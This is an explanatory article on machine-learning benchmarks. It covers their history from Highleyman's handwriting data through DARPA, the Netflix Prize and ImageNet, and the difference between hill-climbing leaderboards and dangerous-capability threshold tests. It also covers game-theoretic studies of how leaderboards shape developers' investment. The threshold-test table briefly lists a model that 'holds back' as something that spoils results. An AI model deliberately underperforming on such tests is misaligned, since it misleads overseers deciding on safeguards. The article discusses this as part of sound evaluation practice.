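# How benchmarks shape machine-learning research: hill-climbing benchmarks and capability threshold tests

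## What a benchmark is and the two uses it serves

In machine learning, where programs learn from examples, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare systems. The tasks may be photographs to label, exam questions to answer or faulty programs to repair. Every system is given the same tasks and scored by the same rule, so separate groups can compare their results. Researchers have relied on such comparisons for decades to decide which methods work. More recently, AI developers and governments have used similar tests to find out whether a system can now do something dangerous enough to call for action.

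A hill-climbing benchmark is one whose score developers try to raise by repeatedly changing a system. A threshold test checks whether a system has reached a stated level of ability. Both can use the same tasks, but the requirements for those tasks differ a good deal.

### The parts of a benchmark

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides a benchmark into four parts: a problem that defines what the system must predict, a data set split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks systems by score. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1998, has all four. The problem is to name the digit in a small grey image. The data are 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, and the metric is the share of test images that a system gets right or wrong. For several years Yann LeCun, one of the data set's creators, kept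 an informal ranking on his website. *Datasets*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, reproduces a snapshot of that ranking from February 1999. A plain linear classifier got 12% of the test images wrong, and a neural network called boosted LeNet-4 got 0.7% wrong. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, and researchers consider MNIST solved.

Written out, the score is just an average. For a model f and a test set of n items, each with an input x and a correct answer y,

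error on the test set = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ is the penalty for each answer (for MNIST, 1 if the digit is wrong and 0 if it is right). Hardly anyone cares about those particular 10,000 digits. Researchers want the expected error, meaning the average penalty over all the digits that the model might meet from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the conditions under which the test-set average is a sound estimate of it: the test data must be independent of the model, the items must be independent draws from a single population, and there must be enough of them.

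Developers train a model on one part of the data and score it on a held-out part, because a model that has trained on the test items may have memorised the answers. Organisers often keep the test answers secret as well. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) assembled nine English sentence-understanding tasks, some with answers that had never been public. Entrants ran their systems on the test inputs and uploaded the output to a website, which scored it and ranked each system on a leaderboard by its average across the tasks. Netflix took a further precaution in its 2006–2009 contest to predict film ratings. It kept about three million ratings secret, used half of them for the running leaderboard, and saved the other half to pick the winner, presumably because it suspected that a score contestants had watched for three years would no longer be fair.

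Benchmarks for large language models, the text-trained programs behind chatbots, often lack some of these parts. Many consist only of test tasks because the models have already trained on much of the internet. Outsiders usually cannot tell what that training data included. Some leaderboards also lack an answer key. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) distinguishes benchmark-style rankings from head-to-head ones, which combine people's preferences between models.

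### Hill-climbing

In hill-climbing, a developer repeatedly changes a system, scores it after each change, and keeps the changes that raise the score. The name comes from mathematical optimisation, and the usual picture is of a walker in fog who cannot see the summit but can feel which way the ground slopes.

The change might be a new network design, a different mix of training data or a reworded prompt. The developer doesn't need a theory of why it helped. *Datasets* describes the practice as trial and error in which anything goes during training, provided that the result looks good in testing. The developer does need a score that is quick and cheap to obtain. The chapter quotes the computer scientist Kenneth Ward Church, who said of the shared speech-recognition tests of the 1980s that researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year ended up testing themselves every hour.

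A whole field can run the same loop. One group publishes an improvement, the next group builds on it, and a leaderboard records the progress. The method relies on splitting data into training and test sets, which Hardt (2025) calls "one simple trick" in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he adds that model builders may do anything with the training set and compete for rank on the test set. He considers this competition the main way machine learning has advanced, though he concedes most of the standard criticisms of benchmarks.

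One of those criticisms is Goodhart's law. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to control something. The familiar wording comes from Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audit in British universities, as quoted in FORRT's open-research glossary: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

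This can happen to a benchmark because the loop keeps any change that raises the score, including one that exploits a quirk of the test. The score is informative only because systems that are good at the broad task are usually good at the sample of it in the test. The law is an adage and gives no estimate of how much damage this does. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a statistical study that puts many benchmarks on a common scale, looked for such damage. It labels a benchmark "optimized-for" if a leading AI company has ever publicly reported a score on it, then compares the ability estimates from those benchmarks with the estimates from the rest. It found no statistically significant evidence that companies were optimising for benchmarks or reporting scores strategically. This is only weak reassurance, because publishing a score is a loose sign of having trained for the test, and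 a company can optimise for a test without ever publishing the result.

### Threshold tests

In the 2024 interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, Filan asked Barnes, a co-founder of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), what makes something an evaluation rather than a benchmark. Barnes thought the choice of word unimportant but described a real difference in the work. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, starts from a threat model, an account of how something very bad might happen, and looks for the measurement that would reveal most about it. It then tries to establish exactly how much evidence the measurement provides. The maker of an ordinary benchmark may have no specific question in mind, or may want to measure an abstract ability that nobody has connected to real-world outcomes.

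Barnes also said that "a benchmark is usually just a data set", whereas METR thinks in terms of a protocol. The testers run the model on a set of development tasks and remove the failures that have nothing to do with its ability. They then run it on the test tasks and watch for signs that the measurement has gone wrong. In her example of a spurious failure, a task that works from a researcher's laptop is impossible for the model because the model's code runs in a data centre and a website blocks it as a bot.

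Threshold tests need the extra care because people may take a model's failure as reassurance and release the model, so somebody has to check that it failed because it lacked the ability. On a leaderboard, a failure lowers the model's score, which gives its developer a reason to find out why it failed.

METR has designed some tasks explicitly as red or yellow lines. One that Barnes mentioned tests whether a model can improve the efficiency of running AI models as much as a top research engineer could in a day. The purpose of such a task is to settle beforehand that a given performance calls for serious precautions, not to rank current models.

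Carter Musheno draws a similar contrast in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. People generally use benchmarks to learn whether a model can perform certain tasks. Testers of dangerous capabilities, he argues, need to learn how that performance changes a credible path to harm. He calls the point at which a specified harmful outcome becomes feasible for a specified actor a "gate". A novice and a state laboratory start at very different distances from the same gate, so a model that makes no practical difference to one may make the outcome feasible for the other. A pass mark on a test is therefore a proxy for a real-world threshold, and someone has to justify the link between the two.

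### The two uses compared

| | Hill-climbing benchmark | Threshold test |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Which system scores higher, and did the last change help? | Has this system reached the stated level of ability? |
| Who acts on the answer | Researchers and developers choosing what to build next; customers choosing a system | A developer or government deciding on safeguards, release or a pause |
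| Is a higher score welcome? | Yes, it is the aim | Often not: when the ability is dangerous, a high score brings costs and delay |
| Headroom needed | Room above the best current system, so that improvements show | Tasks hard enough to reach the threshold; room far above it matters little |
| Costliest error | Taking luck or memorised answers for progress | Concluding that a system is below the threshold when it is above |
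| What spoils the result | Training on the test tasks; unequal testing conditions | Weak prompting or tools; a model that holds back; tasks with no firm link to the threat |

Suppose models A and B attempt the same 100 tasks, and A solves 62 while B solves 65. A competitor cares only about the three-task gap, because it puts B above A on the leaderboard. That gap may well be luck, since each score has a standard error of nearly five tasks if each task is an independent trial. A decision-maker who has set a threshold of 50 can ignore the gap, because both models have crossed the threshold and either result triggers the action the decision-maker promised.

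If each model solved twenty fewer tasks, A would solve 42 and B would solve 45. The competitor's situation would be the same. The decision-maker would be in a much less certain position, because a better prompt or an extra tool might lift either model past 50, and B's score is only about one standard error below that.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises testers in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to always score answers in a way that is comparable across models. Whether testers should also use the same prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test. If they want to know what a model is capable of, they may have to tailor the prompt to that model, because its results on a poorly suited prompt are weak evidence of what it could do with a good one.

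The headroom row in the table also needs explanation. A model that fails an easy test is very unlikely to manage the harder task that people fear. For some years, low scores on easy tests were therefore an implicit argument that models were safe to release, as the news site Transformer observed in *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. Passing an easy test removes that reassurance but doesn't show that a model is unsafe, so testers then need harder tasks.

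Hardt reports in his essay that model rankings carry over surprisingly well from one data set to another, at least among image classifiers, but absolute scores do not, even between similar data sets. This is a bigger problem for decision-makers who use thresholds than for competitors, who need only the ranking, because a threshold is an absolute score.

### Differences of use and differences of vocabulary

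Whether a list of tasks is a hill-climbing benchmark or a threshold test depends on how people use its scores, not on the tasks themselves. Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt the view, from educational and psychological testing, that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, and that each interpretation needs its own supporting assumptions. In their example, engineers can use WeatherBench, a weather forecasting benchmark, to track whether their methods are improving. A policymaker can use the same scores to choose a forecasting model for deployment, but that choice is justified only if the scores reflect the consequences of acting on the forecasts. Barnes told Filan that METR's work on a threat might end up distilled into something like an ordinary benchmark.

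The vocabulary is not settled. The International Network uses "evaluation" for a set of tasks, but notes that others call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the testing activity as a whole. *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (2020) distinguishes benchmarks from "milestone challenges", which are specific problems to solve under stated constraints. A milestone challenge sounds like a threshold test, except that game-playing researchers all hope the challenge will be solved. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology was still asking which terms the field should standardise, in its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

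"Diagnostic" is the term most likely to mislead, because it has two meanings. A threshold test is also called a diagnostic test, as in medicine, where a reading past some cut-off leads to treatment. In language processing, an older meaning survives in the term "diagnostic set", which is a collection of tasks built to show which kinds of error a model makes. GLUE includes a diagnostic set alongside its nine scored tasks, with 1,100 labelled examples, each tagged with the linguistic phenomena it exercises, such as double negation or world knowledge. One example pairs "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" with "I have never seen a hummingbird". The second sentence implies the first, but not the reverse, and a model that gets this wrong may have trouble with the double negative.

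Wang and colleagues offered GLUE's diagnostic set "not as a benchmark, but as an analysis tool" for studying errors and comparing models qualitatively. They did not expect results on it to reflect a model's overall performance, and they set no pass mark. The older sense of "benchmark" is still in use, and the confusion persists. *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025), for example, tabulates GLUE's diagnostic examples by phenomenon under the heading of benchmarks.

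## How shared test sets turned research into a competition

Competition around benchmarks developed over about fifty years without an overall plan. Researchers first shared a set of test data. A government funder then added a fixed scoring rule and a neutral evaluator, and a company later added prize money and a public ranking. By the 2010s, anyone with an internet connection could download the data and compete.

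### Highleyman's data

In the late 1950s several American laboratories were trying to make computers read handwritten letters and digits. Only the inventors of each method had tested it, so researchers could not agree on which methods were better. W. H. Highleyman and L. A. Kamentsky at Bell Labs built a scanner that turned handwriting into punched cards. They had fifty people write out the 26 letters and ten digits, which gave them 1,800 characters. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024), a history of benchmarking, treats this data set as the first of three turning points.

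An early result showed the value of shared data. Bledsoe and Browning had reported that their method recognised 78.4% of hand-printed characters. When Highleyman and Kamentsky duplicated the method and ran it on their own characters, it recognised 19.6%. The first figure may still have been right, since the two groups used different characters, but an accuracy figure means little without the data behind it. Bledsoe then tried his method on Highleyman's data, training it on the characters of 40 writers and testing it on those of the other ten. Orr and Kang think this was probably the first documented split between training and test data.

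In 1963 Highleyman offered to mail the data to anyone who would pay for copying and shipping. He described it as an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard", and thought a formal standard would need much more careful design. Researchers adopted it anyway, largely because it was available. They could now compare methods across laboratories, but still no neutral party judged the results, and no sponsor tied funding to the scores.

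### DARPA's common task

Sponsors took an interest in scores after they stopped believing researchers' promises. In *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the speech recognition pioneer, the linguist Mark Liberman (2010) traces this loss of trust to John Pierce, a senior executive at Bell Labs. Pierce chaired a committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. In 1969 he published a letter that did even more damage, this time to speech recognition. He wrote that most people in the field behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers", building elaborate systems that did very little or failed in obscure ways, and that nobody gained any sure knowledge from the attempt. Most American companies and universities then left the field or limited themselves to very narrow problems, such as recognising single words from a small vocabulary.

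Jelinek, who joined IBM in 1972, found a way of working that addressed Pierce's complaint. His group ran competing algorithms on the same training and test data and scored them automatically with a fixed formula. Even when an idea failed, researchers had a score to try to beat with the next one. From the mid-1980s Jelinek also tried to cut costs by sharing the development of dictionaries and text collections with outsiders, and Liberman traces the government programme partly to that effort.

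That programme came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. Its staff had struggled to judge whether years of ambitious projects had achieved anything. As an example of how much researchers had promised, Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a 1966 project in which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose research DARPA strongly supported, asked a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. When the programme manager Charles Wayne started a new speech-recognition effort in 1986, he required every group to work on the same defined task and accept the same measure of success.

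This arrangement became the Common Task Framework, which the statistician David Donoho describes in *50 Years of Data Science*, a paper based on a 2015 talk. Enrolled competitors receive a public training data set, in which each observation comes with measurements and a correct label, and try to infer a rule that predicts the label. A referee runs each submitted rule on test data that the competitors cannot see and automatically reports the score. In Wayne's programme, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) acted as referee and supplied the test data. The programme made whole research groups compete, as Jelinek had done with algorithms inside a single company.

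Funders and researchers both disliked the evaluations at first. Orr and Kang quote an objection from the funding side, that no amount of measurement will turn water into gasoline, and a researcher's complaint that it was "like being in first grade again". Yet in Kenneth Church's account in *Datasets*, these researchers ended up testing themselves every hour. A test every six months lets a sponsor decide whether to keep paying, but hourly tests are useful to the researchers themselves, even without a sponsor watching. Some laboratories joined the evaluations without any DARPA money.

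The programme also paid for TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech named after Texas Instruments and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It contains about five hours of speech from 630 people, who each read ten sentences, and is divided into training and test sets. The makers released a prototype on CD-ROM in December 1988 and an improved version in October 1990. A laboratory with the disc could run the hourly loop by itself.

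The disc also determined whose speech systems were tested on. *Datasets* reports that the speakers were mainly employees of Texas Instruments, that 70% were men and that the documentation recorded 578 of the 630 as White. The makers recorded a few people with foreign accents or with speech or hearing abnormalities, but left those recordings off the disc. A group could therefore keep lowering its error rate on TIMIT without finding out how well its system handled such voices.

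### The Netflix Prize

DARPA's tests mostly drew research groups already working in the field. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, opened a contest to the public. It offered $1 million for a program that predicted customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. Entrants received about 100 million ratings that 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 films. A public leaderboard showed each team's score, submission time and progress towards the 10% target.

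The leaderboard made the rivalry continuous. Participants later described refreshing the page in the contest's final hours to check their standing. *Datasets* counts 44,014 submissions from 5,169 teams, while Orr and Kang give roughly 40,000 teams, which probably includes teams that signed up but never submitted anything. Students and hobbyists competed with established academics. They came for the data as well as the money, because companies rarely let outsiders see data on that scale.

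BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a team led by AT&T researchers, reached the target in June 2009 by combining 104 algorithms. Netflix paid the prize but never used the winning system, because its engineers judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the work. Netflix also had less need to predict star ratings for films, the task on which the leaderboard had ranked teams since 2006, because it had launched streaming in 2007 and could now observe what people watched, paused or abandoned.

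Releasing data publicly also put privacy at risk. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov identified some of Netflix's supposedly anonymous customers by matching their ratings with public ones on the film site IMDb. After lawsuits and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, Netflix cancelled a planned second contest. The format still spread. Kaggle, a company founded in 2010, organised hundreds of such contests for other organisations before Google bought it in 2017.

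### ImageNet

ImageNet began as a large collection of pictures arranged by the nouns in WordNet, a database of English words. Its creators gathered candidate images from search engines and the photo site Flickr, then paid about 49,000 online workers in 167 countries to check them. From 2010 to 2017, a yearly contest used part of the collection. The contest's best-known task was to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, and *Datasets* counts 118 dog breeds among them. Dog breeds suited computer-vision researchers, who wanted to make progress on problems with many similar classes.

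Companies joined the competition too. Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, recalls that telling a Blenheim spaniel from a Welsh springer became "a matter of serious rivalry". He says ImageNet was central to the advances in image classification that made deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) the leading method of the 2010s.

Much of this competition took place outside the annual event. Researchers could download the 2012 contest data and report a score on it in a paper at any time. CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, required less computing power, so researchers often tried designs on it first and scaled up the promising ones to ImageNet. Hardt cites a count of more than 15,000 papers with CIFAR-10 results, which doesn't include the many test runs behind each paper.

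### Why nobody had to declare a contest

Most benchmarks became contests without being announced as one, unlike the Netflix contest, which had rules and a prize. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, put a collection of data sets online for other researchers. *Datasets* quotes the computer scientist Pat Langley, who remembered that people adopted it rapidly because it was easy to use and let them compare their results with earlier findings on the same tasks. Those comparisons were enough to start research groups trying to beat each other's scores.

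Suppose a group reports 91% accuracy on a public data set, and a second group reports 92% on the same data with a different method. Anyone can now rank the two methods without understanding either. When a third group submits a paper, the reviewers will want to know how its method does on that data, and the group will have to explain a result of 90%. The 92% has become the third group's target, although nobody set it as one. If the third group reaches 93%, the fourth faces a higher target.

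Orr and Kang, drawing on a history of ImageNet, write that a team may choose a data set just because it is convenient or because they like it. If the team's model succeeds and other papers cite it, later teams have to use the same data to show that their own models are better. Freiesleben and Zezulka use Hardt's term "iron rule" for the resulting norm that researchers justify a new algorithm largely by beating the best existing score.

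Programme managers, researchers and companies all benefit from good benchmark results. Wayne judged his programme by its recognition scores, and rising scores helped him defend its budget. In machine translation, Yvette Graham writes for the OECD, winning a shared task identifies a team as a world leader. Companies use record scores to promote products. When Google launched its Gemini models in 2023, it tested them on more than 50 benchmarks and claimed the best result to date on 30. Orr and Kang expect developers of later models to face pressure to report results on the same tests. A competition can develop without anyone wanting one. A reviewer may only want a quick way to check a claim, and a sponsor may only want evidence that the money is achieving something.

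### The case for the arrangement

Liberman credits the common task with lowering barriers to entry by giving newcomers a well-defined problem and the data needed to work on it. It also gave researchers shared goals and assumptions. Perhaps most importantly, it gave funders proof of gradual progress, which justified decades of steady support before the technology succeeded commercially. He calls the method "nearly glamour- and deceit-proof". A sponsor who distrusted a laboratory's account of its own work could check the referee's score. In his 2018 workshop slides, *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, he adds that common tasks built research communities across organisations and countries.

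Liberman's boldest claim is that speech recognition and machine translation became quite usable through a very large number of small improvements, without any major breakthrough. Pierce had thought that engineers should wait until scientists had laid the foundations, but in Liberman's account they did not wait. Liberman was writing in 2010, before deep learning transformed both fields, so his claim covers the earlier decades of slow gains.

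Donoho thinks statisticians have undervalued this framework. He calls it the "crucial but unappreciated methodology" behind the success of predictive modelling, and in *50 Years of Data Science* he describes the framework combined with a culture of prediction as machine learning's "secret sauce". Narayanan (2024), in a set of course notes titled *Pre-read*, quotes his view that no other idea from the field is so neglected in statistical training. According to *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Donoho later broadened his explanation and attributed some of the recent rapid progress to "frictionless reproducibility", meaning shared data, shared code and competitive challenges.

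It is hard to say how much credit the framework deserves. Liberman himself points out in *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science* that computers became far faster over the same decades, and digital text and speech far more plentiful. Sparck Jones was more guarded in *Automatic language and information processing* (2001). She reported the claim that DARPA's evaluations had significantly raised performance, as defined by the evaluations' own measures, but noted that these laboratory tests made very strong assumptions.

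Evidence from outside the scoring system is more persuasive. People use speech recognition, for example. Freiesleben and Zezulka also point to CASP, a protein structure prediction contest that began in 1994. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for models that had far outperformed earlier methods in that contest.

The openness that helped newcomers also has limits. A 2021 draft of *Datasets* observed that speech recognition no longer had a major open benchmark on which an outsider could train a model to rival commercial ones. Hardt is drawn to the argument that benchmarks give large technology companies a structural advantage.

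Hardt nevertheless defends benchmarks, though his reasons partly conflict with Donoho's. Donoho's referee keeps the test data hidden, which statisticians recommend because a test set stops being an independent check once people have used it to choose their models. Machine-learning researchers instead put their test sets on the internet and scored models on them repeatedly. Hardt writes that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did", and he thinks the field avoided the expected problems mostly through luck. So the secrecy in Donoho's recipe may have mattered less than the sharing and competition, at least for deciding which of two models was better.

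### Benchmarking as a sport

Orr and Kang tell much the same history with less admiration. They define a sport as an activity in which people compete for recognition under standard rules. They compare a benchmark data set to a basketball court, whose standard markings make a win in Toronto comparable with a win in New Orleans. A shared data set makes two laboratories' results comparable in the same way, and it also defines what counts as scoring.

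Orr and Kang's argument is about what the field accepts as knowledge. They borrow from Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer's history of early experimental science, in which an experiment gained credibility when other people could witness it or read a full account of it. Highleyman's cards similarly let researchers who had never met check one another's results. DARPA's scores also let funders follow progress without relying on the engineers' word. On the Netflix leaderboard, they argue, rank became the definition of success. Over time it became easy to forget how arbitrary the data had been, even though Highleyman had said so in print. They conclude that benchmarking puts competition and actionable results ahead of construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

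The Netflix story supports part of this, because it shows that a team can win a contest with a system the sponsor doesn't want. It is weaker evidence that the contest failed as research, since *Datasets* credits it with years of academic interest in the underlying prediction problem. Orr and Kang acknowledge that they chose three striking cases and may have missed fields that developed differently. They do not claim to know whether researchers should reform benchmarking or replace it.

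Some of the criticism comes from people who welcomed the change. Church praised Wayne for reviving the field, but he and Valia Kordoni later argued in *Emerging Trends* (2022) that chasing record scores squeezes out cooperation between rival groups and work across disciplines. They also worry that it could encourage claims of superhuman performance and raise expectations that nobody can meet. This might bring on another "AI winter", a period in which funders lose faith and withdraw, like the one Wayne had introduced the tests to end.

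## How a leaderboard changes what developers invest in

A developer that wants to climb a leaderboard can spend its effort improving its model's coding or creative writing, practising the leaderboard's own tasks, or entering several versions of the same model. Several groups of researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out which of these strategies a leaderboard rewards.

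Much of this work concerns head-to-head leaderboards, especially the website LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, now Arena). A visitor sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one, and the site combines the votes into a rating for each model. A model's rank therefore depends on the other models, so it can drop even if the model hasn't gotten worse.

### Dividing investment among capabilities

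*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, by Naveen Raman, Fei Fang and Yiling Chen, treats model development as a contest. Each developer divides its investment among several capabilities, such as coding and mathematics. Developers differ in how much they get for their money, and each has a production function that gives the capability levels it reaches with a given investment. Developer i chooses its investments to maximise

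average over rivals j of [Σₖ wₖ σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)] − c(Σₖ xᵢₖ)

Here xᵢₖ is what developer i invests in capability k, and θᵢₖ is the level it reaches. The function σ turns its lead over rival j into a probability of winning a vote. wₖ is the weight of capability k in the overall comparison, and c is the cost of the total investment. The developer maximises its weighted win rate minus that cost. With the usual logistic curve, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), two equally capable models each win half the votes, and a model with a lead of 1 wins about 73%.

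Raman and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of investments where no developer would gain by changing its own while the others keep theirs. One exists if returns on investment diminish fast enough compared with the curvature of σ. Otherwise, the contest may never settle. Suppose returns don't diminish at all and voters nearly always pick the slightly better model. If two developers were tied, each would gain by moving slightly ahead. If one moved ahead and the other gave up, the second would do better to overtake the leader by investing twice as much as it did.

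### Two developers who specialise

Their simplest example has two developers and two equally weighted capabilities. Investing x in capability 1 brings a developer to level a·log(1 + x) in it, and investing x in capability 2 brings the developer to level b·log(1 + x). Developer 1 is good at the first capability (a = 1) and poor at the second (b = 1/4), while developer 2 has the opposite strengths (a = 1/4, b = 1). A total investment of s costs s/18.

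Suppose each developer invests 1 in its strong capability and nothing in its weak one. Developer 1 then leads by log 2 in capability 1 and trails by log 2 in capability 2, which gives it win probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Whether it would want to change its investments depends on how the return on a little extra investment compares with the cost. The return is the capability's weight times the slope of the win curve times the rate at which investment raises the capability. The slope of a logistic curve at win probability p is p(1 − p), which is 2/9 in both capabilities.

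| Developer 1 | Capability 1 (strong) | Capability 2 (weak) |
|---|---|---|
| Investment so far | 1 | 0 |
| Win probability | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Return on a little more investment | 1/2 × 2/9 × 1/2 = 1/18 | 1/2 × 2/9 × 1/4 = 1/36 |
| Cost of a little more investment | 1/18 | 1/18 |

Developer 1 has invested in its strong capability up to the point where extra investment only just pays for itself. Because returns diminish, investing more would lose money. In its weak capability, even the first bit of investment would return only half its cost, so developer 1 invests nothing there. The same reasoning applies to developer 2 with the capabilities swapped, so neither has a reason to change its investments.

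This result depends on the size of the gap in efficiency. If each developer's efficiency in its weak capability were above 1/2 instead of 1/4, the return there would exceed 1/18 and both would begin to invest in it. If both developers had an efficiency of 1 in everything, each would invest 1.25 in each capability and their models would be identical.

After specialising, each developer still wins half the votes overall, the same as if neither had invested, but has spent 1/18. Users benefit because each capability now has one developer working on it.

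### When models become alike

Raman and colleagues measure how similar two developers are by taking the cosine of the angle between their lists of capability levels. The cosine is 1 when the lists are in the same proportions, even if one developer is better at every capability, and 0 for the two specialists above.

Developers with identical production functions have an equilibrium in which they build identical models. If their production functions differ slightly, their models still have similar capability profiles, as long as small differences in production don't cause large differences in investment around that equilibrium. Profiles stay distinct when developers persistently differ in how much it costs them to improve one capability relative to another, and not just in overall strength.

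Developers that use different methods can still build similar models. In another of the paper's examples, each of two inputs affects both capabilities, and the second capability carries 65% of the weight. One developer spends all its money on the first input, and its rival spends everything on the second. Both models end up strong in the second capability and weak in the first, and the cosine is about 0.99999. Each developer chose the input that was its cheapest way to improve the capability the evaluator rewarded most. An evaluator can therefore change what developers build by changing the weights.

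### What happened on LM Arena

Raman and colleagues compared these ideas with LM Arena ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations, collected between March 2024 and September 2026. They focused on eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. To find each developer's relative strengths, they took its top model's ratings and subtracted the developer's overall level and the difficulty of each category.

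In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer's models were either better in every quarter than their overall level would suggest, or worse in every quarter. Cohere's models were persistently better at creative writing, for example, and Anthropic's were persistently worse in the English category. Developers as a whole did not share a common profile of strengths and weaknesses, although some clusters did, such as Google and Meta. Relative strengths grew for a time and then shrank, so specialisation weakened in the later data.

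Developers also tended to catch up where they were behind. Across 106 releases by 12 developers, trailing the best rival by 10 more points in a category was associated with 4.8 points more improvement there. Unlucky votes could explain part of this, because a rating that is too low exaggerates both the model's gap and its successor's improvement. Correcting for this hardly changed the figure, but the correction covers only noise in the votes. A developer whose last model really was unusually weak in one category might still recover there without aiming to.

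The top of the leaderboard became more crowded. The leader's margin over the 10th-ranked model fell by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026, and its margin over the 50th fell by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew by a factor of 2.4. On the usual rating scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes.

Raman and colleagues acknowledge that these findings do not establish that the leaderboard caused the convergence, because competition and model development evolve together. One of their checks gives another reason for caution. They separated each gap into the developer's own weakness and its rival's strength, and found no evidence that a stronger rival led to a better new model. The catching up was mostly associated with the developer's own weak categories. A developer may well fix those because customers complain about them, even without a public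 ranking.

### When win rate and users' interests diverge

A developer can raise its win rate without making users better off. *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* (Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) analyzes a theoretical market in which users choose among several models for each task and sometimes choose badly. If one model gives answers worth 5 and a second gives answers worth 1, users almost always pick the first. If the second model improves to 4, users pick it 27% of the time instead of about 2%, and the average value they receive falls from about 4.9 to 4.7 because more of them now choose the worse model.

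The same model gives developers a reason to become alike. Suppose an existing AI model gives answers worth 5 on each of two tasks, and a newcomer has a fixed budget of value to divide between them. With a budget of 8, the newcomer should specialise, because putting everything into one task gives an average win rate of 48%, compared with 27% for an even split. With a budget of 12, an even split wins 73% and specialising wins only 50%, since the newcomer can at most win every vote on one of the two tasks. Donahue and Raghavan prove that, in general, a newcomer with a large enough budget maximises its win rate by equalising it across tasks.

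Users would prefer the specialist, because someone who can pick a different model for each task has little use for a second all-rounder that is slightly better than the first. Under the paper's formula for the larger budget, users would receive a total value of about 17 across the two tasks if the newcomer specialised, and about 11.5 if it split its budget evenly.

Donahue and Raghavan propose rewarding a weighted win rate, which multiplies the probability of winning by the value of the answer. In the example, the specialist averages about 6.0 and the all-rounder 4.4. A leaderboard could apply this measure by asking voters for a star rating as well as a preference. The developer might still specialise in a task other than the one users most need, because the weighted win rate favours tasks where existing models are easy to beat.

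This model's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that a developer can move value from coding to writing at a constant rate, which gives it no production-side reason to keep one speciality. Raman and colleagues let developers differ in what they are good at, and those differences can lead them to keep different specialities even when they are all chasing the same win rate. The persistent strengths on LM Arena suggest that such differences are real, but those strengths have shrunk recently, so the more pessimistic account could still be right.

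### Choosing how much each test item counts

Traditional benchmarks weight their items even when nobody has thought about the weights. An ordinary average counts every item equally, so developers gain as much from a point on one item as from a point on any other. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, ask what the weights should be if developers will respond to them.

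Economists use principal–agent models for situations where one party sets a reward and another decides how hard to work for it. In a version adapted to benchmarks, the designer publishes the scoring weights, and a developer then chooses its effort, knowing that effort is costly and that the result depends partly on luck. The developer dislikes risk, since an expensive training run may fail to raise the score. The designer wants the weights that produce the most value for society after subtracting the cost of the effort and the risk.

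For a single item, let w be the social value of a point of improvement, x the ease with which effort improves the item, s the noise in its score, and r the developer's dislike of risk. If the item has weight v, the developer's effort raises expected performance by xv. The designer therefore maximises

wxv − ½xv² − ½rsv²

where the three terms are the social value, the cost of effort and the cost of risk. The best weight is

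v* = xw / (x + rs)

The best weight is close to the item's social value when effort works well and the score is precise, but it shrinks towards zero when noise dominates, because a large weight would then mostly expose the developer to luck. Suppose two items are each worth 1. If x is 4 and rs is 1 for the first item, and x is 1 and rs is 4 for the second, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, although a plain average would count the two equally.

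With many items, the formula becomes v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw. The matrix M measures how much the effort encouraged by one item also raises the others, and Σ measures the noise in each item and how much of that noise the items share. Part of an item's weight can therefore come from encouraging work that also helps on other items.

Haupt and colleagues looked for weak items in OLMES, a collection of language-model tests that includes science questions and multiple-choice exams. They estimated each ingredient separately:

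- For value, they used a survey of 1,500 workers about which of their tasks they would like AI to take over and where they wanted to stay involved.
- For ease of improvement, they compared versions of a small model that had received different amounts of training of several kinds.
- For noise, they compared copies of an even smaller model trained from different random starting points.

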